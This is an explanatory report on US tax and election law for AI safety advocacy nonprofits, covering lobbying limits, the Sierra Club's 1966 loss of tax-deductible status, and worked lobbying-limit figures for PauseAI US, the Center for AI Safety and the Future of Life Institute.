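# Legal structures and funding rules for AI safety lobbying organizations

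## The legal forms a US advocacy group can take and what each may do

US groups that press for laws on artificial intelligence usually organize as nonprofits. These include AI safety groups, which work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, and many of which rely on gifts from wealthy people and their foundations. The type of nonprofit a group chooses under federal tax law determines how much it may lobby, whether it may back candidates, and whether its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Election law adds rules for groups that spend money on campaigns.

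A new advocacy group might want to publish research on the risks of AI, urge a senator to vote for a bill requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, and help elect a House candidate who supports the bill. If a donor gives it $1 million and wants to deduct the gift, the group can spend the money on the research and a limited part of it on lobbying the senator, but none of it on the candidate. If the donor gives up the deduction, a single organization of a different type can do all three, as long as campaign work is not its main activity.

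Limits on lobbying and campaign work generally tighten as the tax benefits to the organization and its donors grow, according to the congressional Joint Committee on Taxation staff's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022).

### Five legal forms

A public charity, or 501(c)(3), is the usual legal form for research and education. It is named after the section of the Internal Revenue Code that exempts it from income tax, and its donors can deduct what they give. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's activities, and a charity may not take part in a candidate's campaign (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Congressional Research Service). Most charities can choose to have their lobbying judged instead by a dollar limit that depends on their budget. A charity gives the Internal Revenue Service (IRS)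 the names of its large donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in the year, but the public does not see them.

A private foundation is also a 501(c)(3), with deductible gifts and the same ban on campaign work. Its money typically comes from one person, family or company, whereas a public charity draws on many sources. Congress put foundations under stricter rules to prevent abuse. A foundation pays a penalty tax on any money it spends on lobbying, and anyone can look up its large donors. Since foundations mostly make grants, these rules would affect the imagined group mainly by limiting what a grant can pay for.

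A social welfare organization, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit, and lobbying can be its only activity provided the lobbying serves its purpose of promoting the common good. It may also support candidates if that is not its primary activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts from their income taxes, but the gifts are free of gift tax. Donors' names usually stay private. Under a 2020 IRS rule, the organization reports the size of each large gift but keeps the donor's name in its own files, which the IRS can ask to inspect. A donor who earmarks money for a campaign advertisement can lose that privacy, because election law requires the group to report such donors.

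In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on corporations and unions using their own funds for certain campaign messages. Most nonprofits are corporations, so a 501(c)(4) may now buy an advertisement telling people to vote for a candidate who backs an AI bill, as long as it does not coordinate with the campaign. Such spending is called an independent expenditure. Corporations, including incorporated 501(c)(4)s, still generally may not contribute to federal candidates.

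A traditional political action committee, or PAC, collects contributions and gives them to candidates, and federal election law caps both what it receives and what it gives. A super PAC pays for its own advertising, independently of every campaign, and does not give to candidates. It may accept contributions of any size because a federal appeals court lifted the caps in 2010, soon after *Citizens United*. Both kinds of committee are political organizations under section 527 of the tax code, meaning they exist to influence who holds public office. Their donors get no tax deduction, and the committees must disclose who those donors are.

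Neither committee is well suited to lobbying. The tax exemption in section 527 covers efforts to choose officeholders, but generally not efforts to persuade them about a bill. The University of Texas' undated guide, *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities*, lists lobbying by these groups as permitted but taxed. The table below combines rules from Chung, the Joint Committee on Taxation paper, and an IRS comparison chart.

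| Form | May it lobby? | May it support candidates? | Are gifts deductible? | Can the public see who the donors are? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes, within limits | No | Yes | No, but the IRS gets the names of large donors |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Only at the price of a penalty tax | No | Yes | Yes, for large donors |
| Social welfare organization, 501(c)(4) | Yes, without limit | Yes, if this is not its primary activity | No | Usually not |
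| Traditional PAC | Marginally, and it pays tax on the money | Yes, including capped gifts to candidates | No | Yes |
| Super PAC | Marginally, and it pays tax on the money | Yes, without limit, but only independently of campaigns | No | Yes |

### Direct and grassroots lobbying

Tax law defines lobbying more narrowly than ordinary speech, which uses the word for almost any attempt to sway a government. Only activity that meets the legal definition counts against a charity's lobbying allowance. The Treasury Department's definitions are in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Strictly, they apply only to public charities that have chosen the dollar limit.

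Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or a legislator's staff that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. If an advocacy group's policy director emails a Senate aide, "Please support the AI incident reporting bill," she is lobbying directly. Giving the aide a paper on how AI systems fail is not direct lobbying if the paper takes no position on any bill or proposal. Specific legislation includes proposals that nobody has introduced, so asking legislators to copy another state's AI law also counts. Because voters make the law in a ballot initiative, a charity that tells them how to vote on one is lobbying directly.

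Grassroots lobbying is communication with the public that refers to specific legislation, takes a position on it, and includes a call to action. A newsletter would qualify if it said, "The AI incident reporting bill would prevent disasters. Call your senator and ask for a yes vote." Without the second sentence, it would generally not count as lobbying, even though it praises the bill to thousands of readers.

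Treasury recognizes four kinds of call to action:

- telling readers to contact a legislator;
- printing a legislator's address, phone number or similar details;
- supplying a petition, postcard or something similar for readers to send;
- naming legislators who will vote on the bill and identifying them as opposed, undecided, the reader's own representative, or members of the committee that will consider it.

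The last item is easy to overlook. A newsletter story that supports the bill and mentions two undecided senators is grassroots lobbying, even though it asks nobody to do anything. Naming the main sponsor to identify the bill does not have this effect.

Under the regulation, a charity's paid advertisement is presumed to be grassroots lobbying if it appears on television, radio or billboards or in a general newspaper within two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill. The advertisement must also take a view on the bill's subject and either mention the bill or urge people to contact legislators about the subject. An advertisement with the words "Support the AI incident bill!" would meet both of these conditions. The charity can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements or that the timing was unrelated to the vote.

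Charities that have not chosen the dollar limit work with looser definitions of lobbying. Chung notes that courts applying the substantial-part test have found lobbying in articles that urged the public to react to general policy positions but named no bill. Not having mentioned a bill is therefore a weaker defense for these charities.

### What a charity can do without lobbying

The most useful exception for a research group covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Despite the name, the work may take sides, but Treasury requires a "sufficiently full and fair exposition" of the facts, so that readers can form their own opinion. Treasury's examples concern pesticides but apply easily to AI. Suppose a group publishes a long study of incident reporting that covers the costs to developers as well as the benefits, concludes that Congress should pass the pending bill, and lists the undecided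 senators on the committee. The study falls within the exception, but it would fall outside if the group added "write to the undecided senators". A two-page fact sheet that left out the evidence against the bill would also fall outside, even if every line were accurate. The group must also make its work available beyond people who are interested only in one side.

The cost of a study can count as lobbying because of how the group later uses it. If the group prepares a report mainly for a campaign and then mails it to 10,000 supporters with a letter asking them to write to Congress, the cost of the report can count as grassroots lobbying along with the postage. Only report costs paid in the six months before that use can count. If the group first gives the report a substantial ordinary distribution, for example to universities and newspapers, only the costs of the copying, the mailing and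 the letter count.

A charity may discuss broad social and economic problems with legislators and the public without this counting as lobbying, even while Congress is considering bills on the same subject. For example, a briefing for congressional staff on whether companies can reliably control advanced AI systems is not lobbying if the speaker does not discuss the merits of any particular bill or urge the audience to act on one.

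A charity is not lobbying when it answers a legislative committee's written request for technical advice. If a Senate committee writes to ask how a bill should define a powerful AI model, the charity's engineers can reply. The request must come from a legislative body, a committee or a subdivision of one. If a single staff member writes for more information and the charity replies with its view of the bill, the reply is direct lobbying unless another exception covers it. Testimony that a charity offers on its own initiative in support of a bill is also direct lobbying.

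Most contact with regulators is not lobbying under this definition because agencies do not pass legislation. Alliance for Justice's guidance on nonprofit advocacy lists agency rules, agency policies and executive orders among the decisions that a charity using the dollar limit can try to influence without drawing on its lobbying allowance. Once Congress had passed an AI incident law, the group could send the responsible agency a complete set of draft rules. Contact with executive officials can still count as lobbying when it is meant to influence legislation. Asking a White House aide to help get the bill through Congress is direct lobbying if that is the main purpose of the contact, and a pamphlet telling readers to write to the president in support of the bill is grassroots lobbying.

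The Lobbying Disclosure Act, a separate statute, defines lobbying differently from tax law. It requires organizations that lobby above certain thresholds to register and report to Congress every quarter. As the law firm Venable explains in Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying*, the act covers contacts with senior executive officials about regulations and executive orders, which tax law mostly ignores, and excludes testimony before a congressional committee, which tax law may count. The same meeting can therefore count as lobbying under one law but not the other, so a charity that does much of this work may need two sets of records.

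### The ban on campaign work by charities

Charities organized under Section 501(c)(3) may do a limited amount of lobbying but may not intervene in election campaigns. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes this prohibition as absolute. It covers contributions, endorsements, and any statement the organization makes for or against a candidate for elective office. Using neutral criteria to rate candidates does not exempt a charity. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled against the New York City bar association for rating candidates for judgeships, although the association had used general standards of competence.

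A charity may hold candidate debates, register voters and publish voter guides if it does so evenhandedly. This is harder for a single-issue group, because the IRS can treat a guide that covers only the group's own issue as a sign of bias. An AI safety charity would run a serious risk if, in October, it mailed every household in a swing district a scorecard of legislators' votes on AI. The IRS has, however, allowed an organization to print the voting records of members of Congress in its regular newsletter after each Congress had ended and send it to its usual small list of subscribers.

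Many officeholders are also candidates, so criticism of a senator's record can look like campaigning. The IRS weighs the circumstances, including whether the statement names a candidate, how close the election is, whether the candidates disagree on the issue, and whether some other event explains the timing. If a charity criticizes a senator's position on the AI bill days before a scheduled vote, the vote explains the timing. The same criticism a week before election day, with no vote pending, is much harder to defend.

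The ban on campaigning applies to the charity itself, and its people may still take part in politics as individuals. A charity's director may endorse a candidate in a personal capacity, without using the charity's funds, publications or events. A charity may not set up a PAC, but according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, its directors may do so as individuals if they use none of the charity's resources.

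A charity that intervenes in a political campaign can lose its exemption and its eligibility for tax-deductible gifts, and it owes a tax of 10 percent of the money it spent on the intervention. If it fails to correct the spending in time, it owes a further 100 percent. Unless it is a church or a related organization, a charity that loses its exemption this way also cannot become a 501(c)(4). The IRS has sometimes spared charities whose violations were small, unintentional and quickly corrected, but it still revokes exemptions. *Determination Letter 202535013* (2025) revoked the status of an unnamed charity for intervening in campaigns on multiple occasions.

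Congress adopted the ban in 1954, after Senator Lyndon Johnson proposed it as a Senate floor amendment. Johnson compared it to the existing limit on lobbying, which he wrongly said denied tax exemption to every group that lobbied. The record contains no other discussion of the ban.

### The argument about public subsidy

If a donor who pays tax at 30 percent deducts a $1,000 gift to a charity, the donor's tax bill falls by $300, so the public in effect pays that part of the gift. The usual justification for these rules is that taxpayers should not have to pay for part of someone else's lobbying.

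In *Slee v. Commissioner* (1930), Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known wording of the idea that political agitation must proceed "without public subvention". The case concerned gifts to the American Birth Control League, which provided free medical care to married women and also sought to change the laws against contraception. *Lobbying Issues*, an IRS training text by Kindell and Reilly, recounts that Hand thought it irrelevant that the cause was controversial. He would have accepted lobbying that only served a charity's own work, but he saw no evidence that the League had stopped there.

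In the Revenue Act of 1934, Congress limited how much a charity could lobby and dropped Hand's test of the lobbying's purpose. In the brief debate, some senators objected to deductible gifts for any group that lobbied. David Reed, the apparent sponsor, wanted the limit to apply only to donors with selfish motives and complained that the text went much further than the committee had intended. The subsidy argument fits the law Congress passed, but judges have stated it more clearly than the legislators did.

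Opponents reply that the limits burden speech, because a charity must limit what it tells legislators or lose the tax status its fundraising depends on. They add that Congress favors some speakers over others, since veterans' organizations may lobby heavily and still receive tax-deductible gifts.

The Supreme Court rejected both objections in 1983, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*, after the IRS had refused charity status to a group that planned to do substantial lobbying. The justices held that Congress had not stopped the group from speaking and had only declined to pay for the speech, and that the benefits for veterans were a permissible reward for past service. The Court also noted that the group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and set up a separate charity, funded by deductible gifts, for its other work.

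## The Sierra Club's loss of tax-deductible gifts in 1966

In June 1966 the Sierra Club, a conservation charity whose donors could deduct their gifts, bought newspaper advertisements against a bill in Congress. The next day the IRS warned the Club that donors could no longer count on the deduction, and two years later the agency ended it permanently. The Club continued as a 501(c)(4), which a charity that lost its status the same way today could not do.

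### The dams, the advertisements and the letter

The bill, H.R. 4671, would have authorized two hydroelectric dams on the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon. Arizona congressman Morris Udall and 36 colleagues sponsored it, and the Johnson administration backed it. The Sierra Club Bulletin (1966) told members that the reservoirs would flood 133 miles of river, 13 of them inside the national park. The dams would only generate electricity for sale, since central Arizona's water was to come from an existing lake far downstream.

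On June 9, 1966, the Club ran full-page advertisements against the dams in the New York Times and the Washington Post. According to *In Appreciation*, Turner's (2023) obituary of the advertising man Jerry Mander, the Times printed two versions, each in half of its copies. David Brower, the Club's executive director, wrote one, which had a single coupon to send to the Club. Mander and his partner wrote the other, which had seven coupons, including ones addressed to the interior secretary and to members of the House and Senate. A charity that printed those seven coupons today would clearly be doing grassroots lobbying.

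On June 10 the San Francisco office of the IRS hand-delivered a letter warning that gifts made to the Sierra Club from that date might not be deductible. The legal ground was the substantial-part test, which the Senate Finance Committee restated that July, without giving a number, in a report on another bill, *Deduction for Income Tax Purposes of Certain Contributions* (1966). The Club had a fair argument that it met the test. According to Manny's *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (2012), a federal appeals court had held in 1955 that a charity spending less than 5 percent of its time and effort on lobbying was within the law, and the Club put the cost of the advertisements at under 1 percent of its 1966 budget. But the test covers everything an organization does, and the advertisements were one part of a long campaign against the dams.

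The timing of the penalty angered people more than the legal theory did. Until then, gifts made during an IRS investigation had stayed deductible whatever the agency decided. Now donors risked losing the deduction before the agency had found anything. A New York Times editorial compared this to punishing someone before establishing guilt. Sheldon Cohen, the IRS commissioner, answered that the law gave the agency no choice, that it would move faster in all future cases, and that the Club's views on the dams had nothing to do with it. Club officers suspected that a member of Congress who supported the dams had called the Treasury, though the Bulletin conceded that the reports were "unverified and probably unverifiable".

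The investigation ended in December 1966. According to *IRS Revokes Sierra Club's (c)(3) Status, in 1966*, from the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, the IRS then told the Club that it was lobbying substantially and proposed to revoke its status as of June. The agency also suggested that the Club might qualify for exemption under another section. The Club appealed. In the August Sierra Club Bulletin (1968), its treasurer, William Siri, complained that the IRS had still not decided. The October Sierra Club Bulletin (1968) reported that the agency had revoked the Club's status by the time the directors met on September 14. The final ruling therefore came in late summer 1968, more than two years after the advertisements.

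Later accounts blur this sequence:

- The Capital Research Center's title puts the revocation in 1966, which is when the IRS proposed it.
- High Country News' *The uncompromising environmentalist behind the Sierra Club* blames the wave of letters to Congress, but the IRS acted within a day, before much mail could have arrived.
- The Sierra Club Foundation's *History* has four advertisements running before the letter came. The Bulletin of that summer describes only those of June 9, and a Wall Street Journal column that it reprinted counted two.
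- Turner mentions wrangling in the courts, whereas the Club's own reports describe an appeal to the IRS. In September 1968 the directors were still considering whether to sue.

The Club lost its eligibility for tax-deductible gifts but won the fight over the dams. In 1967 the administration recommended buying the project's electricity elsewhere, according to the July Sierra Club Bulletin (1967), and Arizona's senior senator introduced a bill without the dams. In September 1968 the Club's conservation director listed the defeat of both dams among the year's achievements.

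### What happened to gifts and membership

The treasurer's reports for these years give the best figures on what the IRS action cost.

| Year | Members | Income from dues | Gifts | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 34,479 | $287,193 | Not listed separately | $1,480,113 |
| 1966 | 44,584 | $379,015 | $224,668 | $1,813,625 |
| 1967 | 63,000 by May 1968 | $477,712 | $252,522 | $2,321,022 |

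Siri reported that the IRS action had discouraged large gifts but had not significantly affected the number of small ones. In the May 1968 Sierra Club Bulletin, the Club's president, Edgar Wayburn, wrote that the action "has cost us dearly in large contributions". Neither put a number on the loss. Total gifts still rose by 12 percent between 1966 and 1967, though they might have risen much more without the warning.

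Tax rates explain why large donors reacted and small ones did not. The top income tax rate in 1966 was 70 percent, so a deductible gift of $10,000 cost a donor paying that rate $3,000 after tax. Without the deduction, which the IRS letter put in doubt, the same gift would cost the full $10,000. A member who added $10 to the annual dues stood to lose a few dollars at most.

The Sierra Club's membership was already growing quickly before the IRS acted. It grew by 30 percent in 1965, the year before the advertisements, by 29 percent in 1966, and at about the same yearly rate up to May 1968. The IRS's action brought the Club publicity and may have helped to sustain this growth, but the figures do not show that the action started the growth or sped it up. The usual account is that the IRS made the Club famous and caused many people to join. The historian Michael Cohen, quoted by the Capital Research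 Center, called the agency's action "a backfire of colossal proportions", and Siri thought its effect on growth was, "if anything, salutary".

The Club could absorb the loss because gifts were a small part of its income. In 1967 book sales and organized trips brought in 65 percent of revenue, dues 21 percent, and gifts 11 percent. Book buyers were not motivated by a deduction. Even so, money was tight by 1968. Wayburn sent members a special appeal, a committee urged a "crash" fundraising program, and the directors asked members to vote on a $3 dues increase.

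### The Foundation that was already there

In 1960 the Club's leaders created the Sierra Club Foundation, a separate charity, because they feared that the Club's growing political work would eventually make gifts to it non-deductible. When the IRS finally ruled in 1968, the Club's lawyer, Gary Torre, assured the directors that the decision did not affect the Foundation's status.

Torre advised the Club to apply for 501(c)(4) status, since the IRS had indicated that it would qualify. The directors agreed and also decided to ask Congress for a private bill restoring the Club's old status. The Club remains a 501(c)(4) today.

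The Club used dues and non-deductible gifts to lobby. The Foundation took in deductible gifts and bequests and made grants for public education and other charitable work. It acted as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that raises money for another organization's charitable projects and is responsible for how it is spent. The Sierra Club Bulletin (1969) reported that the Club also set up a land trust to receive deductible gifts of money and property for preserving scenic areas.

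The Sierra Club Foundation can also pay for some lobbying. According to its *Annual Report 2007*, it has made the 501(h) election and so supports legislative programs "on a limited basis". Much of what it funds is not lobbying. Since 2007 it has sponsored the Club's national campaign to close coal-fired power plants, and owners announced the retirement of more than 300 plants between 2010 and 2020. Such a campaign can try to persuade regulators, electricity companies and the public without asking for a vote on a bill.

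### What Congress changed in 1969 and 1976

Until 1969, private foundations were under the same loose lobbying rule as other charities. Distrust of them had been growing since about 1950. A 1965 Treasury report praised much of foundations' work and found self-dealing in a limited number of cases. Manny thinks Congress seized on the bad cases. Foundations also made themselves unpopular. The Ford Foundation, for example, had given grants to former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy and had paid for voter registration in Cleveland before the city elected a Black mayor. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 introduced the penalty tax on foundations' lobbying, which is in practice a ban.

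Congress left the test for public charities unchanged that year, although a Senate report acknowledged that its vagueness invited "subjective application of the sanction". The Club's defenders had made the same complaint in 1966. Congress acted on it in the Tax Reform Act of 1976, which let most public charities choose a dollar limit on a sliding scale. The IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990) explains that Congress was worried about selective enforcement and about revocation being so severe a penalty for exceeding an unclear limit.

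On that scale, a charity with the Club's 1966 spending of about $1.76 million could spend some $59,000 a year on grassroots lobbying, more than three times the most that the June 9 advertisements could have cost. It is unclear whether the rest of the Club's lobbying that year would have fit under the limit, because its published accounts did not separate lobbying from other work.

The IRS took another fourteen years to turn the 1976 law into workable rules. Its 1986 proposal drew more than 10,000 written comments. In 1988 it proposed a much narrower definition of grassroots lobbying, which added a requirement that the communication include a call to action. That proposal drew fewer than 100 comments, and the final rules of 1990 kept the definition.

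In 1976 Congress also gave charities facing revocation the right to ask a court to rule on their status. While the case is open, individuals can still deduct up to $1,000 in gifts to the charity, even if it eventually loses. This would have helped the Club's small donors, who had hardly reacted to the IRS letter, but it does almost nothing for someone considering a gift of $100,000.

### Section 504 and the closed way out

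The 1976 act also added section 504 to the tax code, which bars a charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status because of substantial lobbying from becoming a 501(c)(4). In 1987 Congress extended the rule to charities that lose their status through campaign work. Without the rule, a charity could build up a fund from deductible gifts, lobby heavily until the IRS revoked its status, and then keep lobbying as a 501(c)(4) with the same fund.

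If the Club's case arose today, the IRS would have to refuse the application that Torre recommended. The Club would become an ordinary corporation, liable for income tax on any profit. Under another law from 1987, it would also owe 5 percent of what it had spent on lobbying in the year it lost its exemption, and its managers might owe tax themselves. The Capital Research Center points out that the directors could found a new 501(c)(4), because section 504 applies to the organization that broke the rule. But Congress had the Treasury write rules against moving a disqualified charity's assets to another organization under the same control, so the new group might have to start without the old one's reserves.

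A charity that expects to lobby heavily therefore has to create its 501(c)(4) before its lobbying endangers its charitable status. In 1960 the Club's leaders instead created a new charity, as a precaution, to hold tax-deductible gifts and left the lobbying in the Club. That worked only because the law still let the Club change its tax status.

### Regan v. Taxation With Representation

The 1983 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit arose because a group wanted to do its lobbying and charitable work through a single charity. Taxation With Representation lobbied on federal tax law on behalf of the general public. The Fourth Circuit's *Taxation with Representation v. United States of America* (1978) records that the IRS recognized it as a 501(c)(4) in 1971, which left it unable to receive tax-deductible gifts and liable for unemployment tax. The group sued for charity status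 and lost. Its organizers also had a charity, which published a journal and litigated tax issues. They then formed a new corporation, Taxation With Representation of Washington, to take over the work of both organizations, but the IRS denied its application for 501(c)(3) status.

An appeals court sided with the group, mainly because of the special treatment of veterans' organizations. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In a footnote to the Court's opinion, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the group could go back to having two organizations if they were separate corporations and their records showed that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying. He did not consider this a great burden.

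Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, agreed with the result but put much more weight on the charity's ability to lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. He thought the lobbying limit alone would be unconstitutional because it would penalize a charity for using its right to speak. A charity that lobbies too much loses the deduction for everything it does, including the research and teaching that Congress wants to support. In his view, the limit is constitutional because the charity can speak through the affiliate and keep the deduction for its other work.

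Blackmun therefore concluded that the First Amendment problems would be "insurmountable" if the IRS tried to limit charities' control over their affiliates' lobbying, because allowing someone else to speak does not make up for restricting a charity's own speech. He also thought the government could not stop an affiliate from saying openly that it lobbies on the charity's behalf.

A concurrence by three justices does not bind lower courts, but the Court itself has since relied on the same point. In 1984 it struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants, partly because stations could not editorialize through an affiliate funded with other money. In 2013 it cited the two-organization structure again when it struck down a rule that required groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal funds. Congress could probably tighten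 the accounting rules between a charity and its affiliate, but forbidding charities to have lobbying affiliates could lead courts to strike down the lobbying limit.

Section 504 can be upheld under this reasoning because a charity can still set up an affiliate in advance. But the rule is hard on a group that learns about it only after the IRS has acted.

### How other movements divided their money

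The NAACP, the civil rights organization, had the same problem a generation before the Sierra Club. Donors could not deduct their gifts to it because it lobbied, above all for a federal law against lynching. In 1940 it created the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, under Thurgood Marshall, to bring court cases with deductible money while the NAACP went on lobbying. The two shared directors until the IRS questioned the arrangement in 1957, and the Fund then became fully independent. This protected the deduction, but the NAACP lost control of the Fund. It later sued to stop the Fund from using the NAACP's initials, and lost in 1985 because it had waited too long to sue.

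Charities have reliably been able to use tax-deductible gifts to fund litigation. In October 1970 the IRS began reviewing charities that sued over environmental, consumer and similar issues. It ended the review about a month later in the charities' favor, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *IRS Issues New Guidelines Applicable to Public Interest Law Firms* (1971).

The National Rifle Association is a 501(c)(4) that collects dues from its members and runs a lobbying arm and a PAC alongside its other programs. In 1990 it added a charity, the NRA Foundation, which raises deductible gifts and funds work such as firearms training and youth shooting programs, partly through grants to the NRA. That money must be spent on charitable work. In 2020 the attorney general of the District of Columbia sued both organizations, alleging that the NRA had drained the Foundation through loans and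 inflated fees. The Foundation settled in 2024 and accepted new controls on its dealings with the NRA.

The campaign for same-sex marriage looks most like AI safety, because much of its early money came from foundations and a small number of rich donors. Freedom to Marry, the national campaign that the lawyer Evan Wolfson founded in 2003, had both a charity and a 501(c)(4). Deductible gifts suited the long effort to change public opinion. But campaigning on ballot measures is direct lobbying, so campaigns like the four that the movement won in 2012 needed large gifts that donors could not deduct. Tim Gill, who had made a fortune in software, divided his giving the same way. His foundation paid for research and education, and in 2005 he started Gill Action, a 501(c)(4), for legislative and election work.

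### What carries over to AI safety groups

The Sierra Club's large donors stayed away for two years because of an IRS letter that was not a final ruling, and the same could happen to an AI safety group. A group that depends on large deductible gifts could run out of money before it won its appeal. The protection that Congress added in 1976 would do little to help, because it covers only $1,000 per person. This risk is a good reason for a group to keep careful lobbying records and to set up a 501(c)(4) before its first big fight over a bill.

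The Club's recovery is harder to copy. It had tens of thousands of dues-paying members and also earned money from publishing and trips, so no single person's decision could ruin it. A group with four major donors depends on each of them. If some are foundations, the 1969 penalty tax means the group cannot simply ask them to replace deductible money with lobbying money. Public anger also helped the Club. Millions of Americans could picture the Grand Canyon, and an IRS dispute with a little-known AI policy group would probably not provoke the same reaction.

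Having a small number of rich donors is an advantage in one respect. Giving up the deduction costs donors in the top tax bracket less than it did in 1966, because it now saves them about 35 cents on the dollar instead of 70. One wealthy supporter of AI safety could also replace the Club's entire 1967 income from dues, between $4 million and $5 million in today's money, with a single non-deductible gift. But the group would then answer to that supporter, whereas the Club answered to its members.

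Reliance on a few donors also creates a legal risk that the Club and its Foundation did not have. The tax code treats a 501(c)(3) as a private foundation unless it shows that it is publicly supported or qualifies in some other way. The usual test requires at least a third of its support over five years to come from the public, and a single donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2 percent of total support. Suppose an AI safety charity raises $10 million in five years, $9 million of it from one philanthropist and the rest in small gifts. Only $1.2 million, or 12 percent, counts as public support. The charity might still qualify under a looser test, which requires at least 10 percent and considers other evidence, such as whether the board is representative. Grants from other public charities generally count in full, so the result also depends on how the money reaches the charity. If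 the charity fails both tests, it becomes a private foundation, and the penalty tax applies from the first dollar it spends on lobbying.

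## How much a charity may lobby: the accounts of PauseAI US and the Center for AI Safety

Most US charities still work under the rule under which the Sierra Club lost its right to receive tax-deductible gifts. Since 1976 they have been able to choose a formula instead, which matters most to small groups that lobby a lot. PauseAI US is one of these groups. It wants an indefinite worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems, and it spent $249,095 in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a research and education charity in San Francisco, is nearly thirty times larger and has a sister 501(c)(4) that can lobby without limit.

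### A rule without a number

The substantial-part test applies to every public charity that has not chosen the formula. The IRS weighs all the facts of the case, including the money a charity spends on lobbying and the hours its paid staff and volunteers put in. The agency has never named a safe level, and the courts have not agreed on one. The 1955 ruling accepted less than 5 percent of a charity's time and effort, but in 1972 another appeals court, ruling against a religious broadcaster, declined to use a percentage and instead balanced the group's political work against its purposes and circumstances. In 1974, the Court of Claims considered percentages along with other evidence in *Haswell v. United States*, and found that a rail passengers' association had lobbied too much when lobbying took roughly a sixth to a fifth of its spending.

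Manny calls the result a "smell test" and points out that courts disagree on what to measure the lobbying against. PauseAI US's 2024 Form 990, the annual return that nonprofits file with the IRS, lists $21,752 in costs for its lobbying program, according to Siviq, a website that republishes these returns. That is 9 percent of the group's total spending but 15 percent of its program spending. Lobbying's share of hours could be higher still, because volunteers do much of it. All of these figures are above the level that the 1955 court accepted and, unless the volunteers' hours are very large, below the level that lost in *Haswell*. A lawyer therefore could not tell the group with confidence whether it passes this test.

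Under the substantial-part test, a charity that lobbies too much in any single year can lose its exemption and owe a 5 percent tax on its lobbying spending. Its managers can together owe another 5 percent, but only if they agreed to the spending knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result.

Manny's main complaint is that a vague rule with a severe penalty scares charities away from lobbying they are allowed to do. In 1987, a House subcommittee similarly thought that the threat of revocation inhibited careful organizations and did little to deter those not trying to comply.

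### The 501(h) election

A charity leaves the substantial-part test by filing the one-page Form 5768. Churches and private foundations cannot use it. The charity can file at any time during the tax year, and the election covers that whole year, so a group that realizes in November that it has lobbied heavily since January can still use the formula for that year. The election stays in force until the charity revokes it, and a revocation takes effect the following year.

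After that, the law looks only at money. The limit depends on exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly what the charity spends on its mission and on running itself. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale:

- 20 percent of the first $500,000;
- 15 percent of the next $500,000;
- 10 percent of the next $500,000;
- 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million, until the limit reaches $1 million.

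A charity may spend its whole lobbying limit on direct lobbying, but no more than a quarter of it on grassroots lobbying.

PauseAI US falls entirely within the first band, so its limit for 2024 would be a fifth of $249,095, or about $50,000. On its Form 990, the Center for AI Safety reported about $7.16 million of spending. Its limit is about $508,000, which is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million and $283,000 for the remaining $5.66 million. A charity that spends $40 million has a limit of $1 million, or 2.5 percent of its spending.

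The Future of Life Institute, a charity best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, is a real example of that size. Its spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*, but its lobbying limit did not rise.

| Charity | Spending in the year | Lobbying limit under the election | Limit as a share of spending | Most that may be grassroots |
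|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US, 2024 | $249,095 | $49,800 | 20% | $12,500 |
| Center for AI Safety | about $7.16 million | $508,000 | 7.1% | $127,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | $17.4 million | $1 million | 5.7% | $250,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | $46.2 million | $1 million | 2.2% | $250,000 |

These limits are approximate because exempt-purpose spending differs from total spending. Exempt-purpose spending includes grants, salaries, overhead and lobbying, but excludes the costs of managing investments, outside fundraisers and a separate fundraising department. PauseAI US recorded $39,227 of fundraising costs in 2024. If all of that were excluded, its limit would fall to about $42,000. With three employees, it probably had no separate fundraising department, in which case most of those costs would count as exempt-purpose spending.

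A small charity also cannot be sure of its lobbying limit until the year is over, because the limit depends on what the charity actually spends, so a failed fundraising round shrinks it. PauseAI US had to plan around that kind of uncertainty. Holly Elmore, who runs the group, told supporters in *AMA PauseAI US needs money* (2024) that a past funder had given the group nothing in its main round, and that the group was fully funded only until the end of the year.

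The scale lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying, so a large charity could raise its total limit by splitting up. Eighty charities with budgets of $500,000 each could together spend $8 million on lobbying, eight times the limit for one charity with the same $40 million. To prevent this, Congress made charities under common control share a single limit. The IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024) has a box for members of such a group, who must list one another's expenses.

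### Going over the limit

A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess. If the Center for AI Safety had made the election and spent $608,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe $25,000. A charity that exceeds both the overall limit and the grassroots limit pays the tax only on the larger excess.

The charity loses its exemption only if its total lobbying for the current year and the three before it is more than 150 percent of its total limits for those years. The IRS applies the same test separately to grassroots lobbying. The Treasury regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, illustrates the calculation with several invented charities.

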